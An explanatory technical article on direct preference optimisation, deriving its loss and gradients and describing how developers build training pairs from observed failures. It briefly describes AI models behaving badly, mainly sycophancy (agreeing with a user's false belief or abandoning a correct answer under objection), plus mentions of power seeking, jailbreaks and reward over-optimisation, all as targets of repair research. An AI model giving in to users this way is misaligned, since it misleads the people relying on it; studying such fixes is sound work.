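# Direct preference optimisation on failure examples: how it changes a language model and how it goes wrong

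## What is preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a working language model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simple and widely used version of it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a substitute that needs less computation than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers use DPO to improve a model's answers in general and to remove particular failures. To remove a failure, they use the failed answer as the worse answer in a training pair.

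Suppose a user writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" and the assistant agrees. That answer is the rejected response. The chosen response corrects the user by saying that the capital is Canberra. Researchers call this failure sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as giving in to the user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The model may well have the right fact in its weights. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should have information about a misconception that half of all people share, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

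### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could open the answer about Sydney: "Yes" with a logit of 2, "No" with 0.75 and "Well" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.12 and 1, which add up to 10.51, so the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, training cannot lower one token's probability without raising that of at least one other.

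The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, a short chosen response might have three tokens: "No", "Canberra", and the end-of-sequence token, which ends the answer. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.09. Products over hundreds of tokens become unmanageably small, so practitioners add the probabilities' natural logarithms instead, which here gives −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −2.41. This sum is the answer's log-probability, measured in nats. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

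If the rejected response is "Yes", "indeed" and the end-of-sequence token, with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, its log-probability is −0.97. This is 1.44 nats higher than that of the right answer, so the model is about four times as likely to produce the wrong answer. Length complicates such comparisons because every further token adds a negative term. A careful paragraph about Canberra will therefore have a far lower log-probability than a two-word wrong answer.

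### Scoring a text and generating one

The sums above use teacher forcing, in which the model scores each token of a supplied text given the tokens that come before it in that text. The 0.5 for "Canberra" is its probability given that the answer starts with "No".

In free generation the model has to produce that "No" itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the answer opens with "Yes" and never reaches the point where "Canberra" becomes likely. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so about one answer in five will open with "No". A correct answer can therefore get a fairly high score even if the model seldom or never writes it.

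Evaluations often adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a temperature of 0.6, which means dividing the logits by 0.6 before the softmax. This sharpens the distribution. It also samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. In the Sydney example, these settings would cut the share of answers that open with "No" from 20% to about 11%. Generation stops when the model emits the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, which is 32,768 tokens in these evaluations.

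### Supervised fine-tuning

After pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict raw text, developers usually turn to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and change the weights of the model $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

the summed log-probability of those answers. This is the same as minimising the ordinary token-by-token prediction loss, as *Select and Improve* (2026) notes. All of it happens under teacher forcing.

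Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small adapters, each a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training fewer weights saves memory. LoRA is also convenient for preference training, which needs a copy of the starting model for comparison, because switching the adapters off restores that model.

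SFT on the corrected answer would probably help with the Sydney prompt. It raises the probability of "No", and since the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of at least one other opening word must fall. But a collection of good answers doesn't show which alternatives are harmless and which are the failure. For example, "Well, it's actually Canberra" is a good reply, but SFT on the single answer "No, Canberra" does nothing to favour "Well" over "Yes".

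Ettinger and colleagues directly compared training on good examples with training on contrasts, although their aim was to improve reasoning rather than repair a failure. They started from a development model with 7 billion parameters that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, lowered the score on every benchmark and brought the average down to 64.5. They then trained with DPO, using the Qwen3 32B answers as chosen responses and answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as rejected ones. The average rose to 72.9. They conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already trained on, so the model could no longer improve by imitating them but could still learn from the contrast. However, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

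### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the established way to learn from comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use in language models through 2020 work on summarisation and InstructGPT (2022), whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models. RLHF usually starts with an SFT model and has three steps.

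**Comparisons.** The SFT model generates two or more answers to each prompt, and people choose which they prefer. Another language model can choose instead, which is cheaper but introduces that model's biases.

**A reward model.** Developers train a second network to give each answer a single number, $r$, so that differences between the numbers predict people's choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

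$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If the reward model gives the correction about Canberra a 2 and the agreement about Sydney a 1, it predicts that 73% of people would pick the correction. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

**Policy training with a penalty.** The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes fresh answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the start:

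$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average number of nats of log-probability that the policy's own answers have gained since that training began. With beta at 0.1, an average gain of 5 nats subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for texts like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

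RLHF requires a lot of computation. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, that PPO, the algorithm that early RLHF systems made standard, requires developers to keep four large models running: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that estimates how well an answer is going at each token. The policy must also keep generating new answers throughout training, which can be slow when the answers contain long reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues assigned 20 machines to generating text and 8 to training on it during the reinforcement learning stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

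### What DPO removed

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which can be used to express the reward in terms of the policy's own log-probabilities. Developers can therefore train directly on comparisons with a simple classification loss, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop that constantly samples from the policy. Training needs only a fixed set of pairs, the model being trained, the reference model and beta.

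In the original experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF. The timing also helped DPO's adoption. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, many groups were struggling to build open RLHF systems when the paper came out in May 2023, and most open models called "aligned" had only had SFT. People didn't find data and settings that worked until about the autumn. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed.

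A drawback of dropping the sampling is that the DPO loss doesn't depend on what the model itself would write. It uses only teacher-forced scores of texts fixed in advance. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the policy has just written, so if the policy starts to produce nonsense, the reward model scores that nonsense.

Some of those fixed texts are much closer to the model's own writing than others. A pair is on-policy if its answers come from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from another source, such as a different model, a person or an old dataset. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both answers from the reference model, so the pairs are on-policy at the first training step but become less so as training changes the model. Off-policy pairs can contain text that the model would hardly ever have produced, even before training.

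### DPO in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

In open training pipelines DPO now often sits between SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In this last stage a program supplies the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on generated code. Olmo 3 follows this order. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report these averages, each from a single evaluation run:

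| Stages of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The differences are small, but they favour keeping the DPO stage. Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, used the same order of stages with on-policy preference data, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), whereas the reasoning version of Olmo 3 relies on the off-policy Qwen pairs. The DPO stage is also light. When *WildTrace* (2026) retrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models to study how to detect training data, SFT took two passes over its data, and DPO took one pass at a learning rate 80 times smaller. Verma's practitioner's manual, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same sequence for an agent that operates web pages, with DPO data taken from guardrail verdicts.

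However, Ettinger and colleagues themselves observe that most recent open projects on reasoning models left out preference tuning. This stage can also worsen the fault in the running example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the training pairs contained no overt case of a model giving in.

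DPO is appealing for targeted repair because it is quick to try. NVIDIA's researchers used it on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to stop the model from calling tools it did not have, and 50 training steps made such calls rare. They still left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had done about as well.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose and test 1,601 ways of reducing ten kinds of failure in small open models. Against power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Against sycophancy, 98% used the model's own non-sycophantic answers as training targets, an approach that builds on earlier work with synthetic data. Chen and colleagues think the agents followed whichever method dominates the literature on each failure, so these shares reflect common practice at least as much as how well the methods work. For jailbreaks and overconfident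 answers, however, the agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

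## How does DPO turn a pair of answers into a weight update?

DPO computes the log-probability of each answer in a pair under both the model being trained and the reference model. It combines these four log-probabilities into one number, the margin, and updates the weights to increase it. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by rearranging the RLHF objective. Each step relies on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are less likely to hold for datasets built from observed failures.

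### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts people's choices from the rewards of the two answers. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ leaves only the difference between the rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. The formula assumes that one number per answer accounts for people's choices, so it cannot describe a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

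The second ingredient is the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, with the KL penalty written out, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This assumes that a fixed price per nat is the right way to limit drift.

Next comes the search for the policy that maximises this objective. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

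$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with a high reward. These scaled values do not generally sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$, and the expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

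$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the correction about Canberra has a reward of 2, the agreement about Sydney has a reward of 1, and beta is 0.1. Dividing each reward by beta gives exponents of 20 and 10, so at the optimum the correction's log-probability is 10 nats higher, relative to the agreement's, than it was under the reference model. A correction that started 5 nats below the agreement would end up 5 nats above it.

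This step assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network has a finite set of weights and can represent only some distributions. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, gives examples in which DPO is then no longer equivalent to RLHF. The trained policy can score worse on the true reward than the model it started from, or even reverse a correct order of preference. Whether this happens depends on which pairs the dataset contains, and the speaker knows of no general way to predict it.

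Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ different texts of just 20 tokens. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The logarithm requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero, which the softmax guarantees. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one function in each such group takes this form without the $Z$ term, so writing rewards this way doesn't limit which choices they can predict.

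The unknown sum $Z(x)$ cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. If the prompts were different, the two terms would generally differ and the sums would stay in the formula.

The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression. Write $\Delta_w$ for the change in the log-probability of the chosen response $y_w$ since the reference model, which is that response's log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\Delta_l$ for the same change in the rejected response $y_l$. The loss is

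$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, and their difference is the margin $m$, so the loss is simply $-\log\sigma(m)$.

This step assumes that the labels are a fair sample of people's preferences, including their disagreements. In a repair dataset, however, the developer has decided in advance that the failed answer is the worse one, so the labels contain no disagreement.

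### The running example in numbers

This example uses fuller versions of the two answers about Australia's capital, each a sentence or two long, and sets beta to 0.1, the default in the original experiments. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 nats to the correction and −35 nats to the agreement, so it is about 148 times as likely to write the agreement.

Training starts from a copy of the reference model. No log-probability has changed yet, so both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Every pair starts at this value, whether the model ranks it rightly or wrongly. After some training the numbers might look like this:

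| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability after training | −38 | −50 |
| Change | +2 | −15 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | 0.2 | −1.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.7 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.7) = 0.168$. Since $\sigma(1.7)$ is about 0.85, the trained model implies that about 85% of people would prefer the correction.

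Most of this progress came from making the rejected response less likely. The correction became about 7 times as likely, while the agreement became about 3 million times less likely. The loss would be the same for any other changes that widened the gap between their log-probabilities by 17 nats. For example, the chosen response could have risen by 17 nats while the rejected one did not change, or the chosen response could have fallen by 3 nats and the rejected one by 20.

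### The gradient

The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin in turn depends on the weights only through the model's own two log-probabilities, because those of the reference model are constants. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

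Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT on that response would. The second term has the same form but the opposite sign, so it lowers the log-probability of the rejected response.

The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, scales both terms and is larger the more the implicit reward favours the rejected answer. In the running example it starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Once the margin has reached 1.7, it is about 0.015, so the pair changes the model's weights less than a third as strongly as at the start. If training on other pairs had instead driven this margin down to −2, the factor would have risen to 0.088.

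Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a version without this weight that raises one log-probability and lowers the other with constant strength. On summarisation prompts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attribute this to lowering likelihood without constraint. The reference model affects the gradient only through the margin that determines the weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference model from training.

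### From answers to tokens

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived each token's contribution in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Every token in both answers has the same weight, $w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$. At each position in the chosen answer, a descent step raises the logit of the actual next token by $w(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, and lowers the logit of every other token $i$ by $w\,p_i$. In the rejected answer, the signs are reversed.

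The first word of the answer about Sydney shows how this adds up. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, "No" 0.20 and "Well" 0.10. The chosen response opens with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes". At the start of training, when $w$ is 0.05, the pushes on the three logits are:

| Opening token | From the chosen response | From the rejected response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | +0.040 | +0.010 | +0.050 |
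| "Yes" | −0.035 | −0.015 | −0.050 |
| "Well" | −0.005 | +0.005 | 0 |

The text before this position is the same in both answers, so the terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel. This leaves a push up on one token's logit and an equal push down on the other's. The logit of "Well" gets no push, but its probability still rises slightly, from 10% to about 10.2% if the logits move by exactly these amounts, because "Yes" loses more probability than "No" gains.

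Because of the same cancellation, any opening that the two answers share adds nothing to the update. Suppose the pair were "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At each of the first five words, the preceding text and the next token are the same in both answers, so the model's probabilities are the same and the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. The first net push is on "Canberra" and "Sydney".

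After the answers diverge, the effects of shared words on the update no longer cancel exactly. For instance, both answers finish with the end-of-sequence token, but it follows "Canberra" in one and "Sydney" in the other. DPO therefore raises the probability of stopping after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Sydney". These changes offset each other only to the extent that the model processes the two contexts similarly.

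The factor $1-p$ is helpful in the chosen answer, because a token that is already almost certain gets almost no further push. In the rejected answer, however, a token with a probability of 0.01 still gets 99% of the full downward push, even though the model would rarely write it.

Backpropagation then converts the pushes on logits into weight changes. Because every context uses the same weights, these changes also affect texts outside the training pairs. Ren and Sutherland split the effect on any other text into three factors: the push itself, the model's current probabilities for the other text, and how far a weight change made for one context moves the logits in another. The third factor measures how similar the two contexts are to the model. Their analysis assumes that this factor stays fairly stable during training, and their measurements on language models broadly supported that assumption.

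Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed this spillover in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. Targeted repair depends on this effect because a user will almost never trigger the exact text of a training pair.

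The DPO loss gives every token in the rejected response the same weight, so it contains no information about which words made that response worse. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found in *From r to Q* that training can still single out the words that matter. They split the implicit reward of an answer into one reward per token, which is beta times the change in that token's log-probability from the reference model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and planted two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave low rewards to the wrong words, while the rewards for the other words changed little. This is a qualitative result from a few examples. A plausible explanation is that ordinary words appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so the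 updates to their probabilities largely cancel over many pairs, while the updates for words typical of errors add up.

### What beta does

In the RLHF objective beta is the price of drift. In the DPO loss it is a conversion rate between nats and reward, and it determines how many nats of change the loss asks for before the pressure eases. The running example has a total change of 17 nats. With other values of beta the same change would have given:

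| Beta | Margin | Loss | Weight | Weight as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.612 | 0.005 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.168 | 0.015 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.04% |

With a beta of 0.5, the pair now has almost no effect on training, while with a beta of 0.01 it still has nearly as much effect as it did on the first step. A small beta therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model, even though the gradient starts out smaller. Common optimisers reduce the effect of that smaller starting gradient because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. Rafailov and colleagues used one of these optimisers, RMSprop, with a learning rate of one millionth.

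Ren and Sutherland also say that a larger beta strengthens the update when the margin is negative and weakens it when the margin is positive. But for a given change in log-probabilities, raising beta weakens the update only once the margin is above about 1.3. Below that, the increase in the factor of beta in front outweighs the decrease in $\sigma(-m)$.

### Why the loss never quite stops pushing

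The weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but it stays above zero at any finite margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.0007 at a margin of 5. Widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss a little further.

Labels that disagree would limit how far the margin grows. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the correction and 20% prefer the agreement, and that the dataset contains the pair in both orders in these proportions. The opposing pushes then balance where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8, at a margin of 1.39. That corresponds to a change of about 14 nats with beta at 0.1 and less than 3 nats with beta at 0.5, so beta limits drift in this case, as the derivation intends.

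There is no such balance when every label for a pair favours the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if people always prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the other answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. The same problem can arise when people disagree but the dataset doesn't record it. If 80% of people prefer an answer but only one or two people label the pair, the labels may easily be unanimous.

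Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at single training steps. In their idealised analysis, a step raises an answer's probability if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. Every step therefore raises the probability of an answer that always wins, because the predicted share never quite reaches 100%.

RLHF starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less exposed to this problem. In practice the separate reward model underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. In a repair run, the developer's choice of learning rate and number of steps usually limits how far DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart.

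### The reference model as an offset

In Rafailov and colleagues' code for the loss, the reference model contributes only one number per pair, the gap between its log-probabilities for the two answers. The code subtracts this from the trained model's gap and multiplies the result by beta. In the running example, the model's gap after training is −38 − (−50) = 12 and the reference gap is −40 − (−35) = −5, so the margin is 0.1 × (12 + 5) = 1.7. Because the reference gap doesn't change during training, developers can compute it once beforehand and then remove the reference model from memory.

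*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model, which is true of the derivation, where the KL penalty shaped the formula for the optimal policy. But DPO doesn't compute the KL divergence during training, because the divergence is an average over answers that DPO never samples.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirm that RLHF and DPO have the same best policies if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches its own optimum. But DPO can have many other solutions. Kim and colleagues show that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after the probabilities of all the answers in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, however the remaining probability is divided among other answers.

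In the running example, the other answers to the prompt hold almost all of the probability. The chosen response has a log-probability of −38, which is a probability of about 3 in $10^{17}$, and the rejected response is even less likely. The loss controls the ratio between these two probabilities but doesn't directly constrain the other answers. Cho objects in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that nothing in the loss makes the chosen response more likely than an arbitrary other text. Whether the model's own answers improve depends on how the update affects them through shared weights.

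The offset also matters for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, which are common in repair work. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* examines this with a simplified loss that drops to zero once the new model's gap is at least as large as the reference gap, so its requirement is weakest on these pairs. If the reference model prefers the rejected response by 5 nats, the new model can reach zero loss while still preferring it by 4.9. If the reference model prefers the chosen response by 5 nats, the new model has to keep the whole lead.

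When the model starts as a copy of its reference, the original DPO loss is 0.693 and its gradient has half of its maximum weight. Training keeps widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers even after it exceeds the reference model's gap. Cho's conclusion that such a model has almost nothing to learn therefore holds for the simplified loss but not for the original, which Cho also says starts close to zero.

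The objection is still partly right, because the weight falls as the model's preference for the right answer grows relative to the reference model's, whether or not the model ranks the two answers correctly yet. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction". It matters more when the reference model prefers the wrong answer more strongly. In the running example, the two answers become equally likely at a margin of 0.5, where the weight is 0.038, still three quarters of its starting value. If the reference model had preferred the wrong answer by 50 nats, which is quite possible with long answers, the two would become equally likely only at a margin of 5, where the weight would be about 75 times smaller than at the start.

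Cho would give the reference gap its own coefficient instead of multiplying it by beta. Two reference models can rank all answers identically and still have very different gaps because one has a sharper distribution, and a separate coefficient could correct for that. Setting the coefficient to zero removes the reference gap from the loss, so the model has to learn the right ranking from the data, but then nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Cho also suspects that DPO's success owes more to luck, tuning and early stopping than to the theory behind it.

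### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments offer some small-scale evidence that DPO can work as its derivation predicts. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from the fine-tuned model and used a sentiment classifier to pick the better one in each possible pair. The classifier also served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence on text the trained models wrote.

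Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. Although the classifier's labels were one-sided, DPO achieved high rewards while staying close to the reference model. The loss therefore leads to the infinite separation that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive only in the limit, and a run of ordinary length can stop well short of it. The pairs were also on-policy at the start of training, unlike those in many repair datasets.

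The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. With greedy decoding, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse at higher sampling temperatures, while DPO was more robust. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

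When GPT-4 judged summaries with a simple prompt, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues relied on a prompt that also asked for concision. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on the DPO comparison 67% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally practical method whose answers beat the dataset's own chosen responses. It roughly matched a procedure that needs far more compute, which samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues used this procedure as a rough stand-in for PPO because they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter base model.

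DPO's win rate in dialogue peaked fairly early and then fell slightly as training continued. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was reward over-optimisation, in which a model keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse, but did not answer the question.

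## How are observed failures made into training pairs, and when does that work?

A repair dataset begins with a list of things the model got wrong. Developers usually turn such a list into training pairs in six steps:

1. Find prompts that trigger the failure, and a test that recognises it.
2. Run the model on those prompts and keep its failed answers as rejected responses.
3. Obtain a better answer to each prompt as the chosen response.
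4. Filter out pairs with doubtful labels or irrelevant differences between the halves.
5. Train with DPO, using the current model as the starting point and the reference model.
6. Generate answers to prompts kept out of training and count the failures again.

In the Sydney example, a developer might write several hundred questions in which the user states a false belief, sample ten answers to each, and have a program check whether each answer gives the correct fact. The developer then drops the questions that the model always gets right. If only some of the answers to a question are correct, a correct one can serve as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. If all ten are wrong, the chosen response has to come from somewhere else.

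### Where the two halves come from

In *DiaWhisper-DPO*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure closely. They had fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe interviews between a doctor and a patient and to label who was speaking. The model often got stuck repeating itself. Li and colleagues ran it on its own training recordings, counted eight repeated tokens in a row as a failure, and sampled about 500 failures as rejected responses. The chosen responses were the existing correct transcripts, so nobody needed to label anything. They did this separately for three training runs with different random seeds, so each model learned from its own failures.

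In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) worked on a similar fault in models that read scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Four fine-tuned models transcribed each of 23,726 pages. With the reference transcription added, every page had five candidate answers and therefore ten possible pairs. A much larger model scored the candidates for completeness, accuracy, formatting and use of the required output structure. Cardoso and colleagues kept 49,170 of the 237,260 possible pairs, with looping transcriptions as the rejected responses wherever they could. They then trained five models with DPO. Only four models had supplied answers, so the training pairs for at least one of the five included none of its own outputs.

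Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, built their rejected responses by hand. Their system, which documents banking software, could get stuck in a loop repeating a business rule, the name of one method in a list of calls, or the closing keyword of a diagram. They wrote variants of the prompts that had caused loops and checked that these did too. They then paired the correct answer with rejected answers that contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats.

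In one example, the two responses share their first four lines. The chosen response continues with a new method name, while the rejected one repeats the fourth line. The first tokens that make a net contribution to the DPO update are therefore those where the loop begins.

All three groups had a correct answer available. Many failures don't have one, so the developer needs another source for the chosen response. An AI agent in Chen and colleagues' study suggested one for sycophancy. The model answers a question, and a fixed template objects ("Are you sure?"). The same model then writes two continuations, the chosen one under an instruction to hold its position and the rejected one under an instruction to concede. The training prompt leaves these instructions out. Both continuations have the model's own style, though neither is quite what it would have written without the instruction. If the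 first answer was wrong, the pair would reward the model for defending a mistake, so the method needs a filter for correctness.

Another option is to edit the failed answer until it is right. This keeps everything except the failure the same, but training on pairs of responses that are too similar can also harm the model. A stronger model can also write the chosen response, as Qwen3 32B did for Olmo 3. This is convenient, but the two responses may differ in length, tone and layout as well as in correctness.

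### Filtering the pairs

A correctly labelled pair can still teach a model the wrong behaviour. If every user in a sycophancy dataset is mistaken, a model can do well on it by contradicting everyone. Matched controls guard against this. In the running example, a control would be a user who says that Canberra is the capital, with plain agreement as the chosen response. Of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study, 55% used matched examples of some kind, and 56% kept a generated example only if it passed a rule-based check or agreed with other samples.

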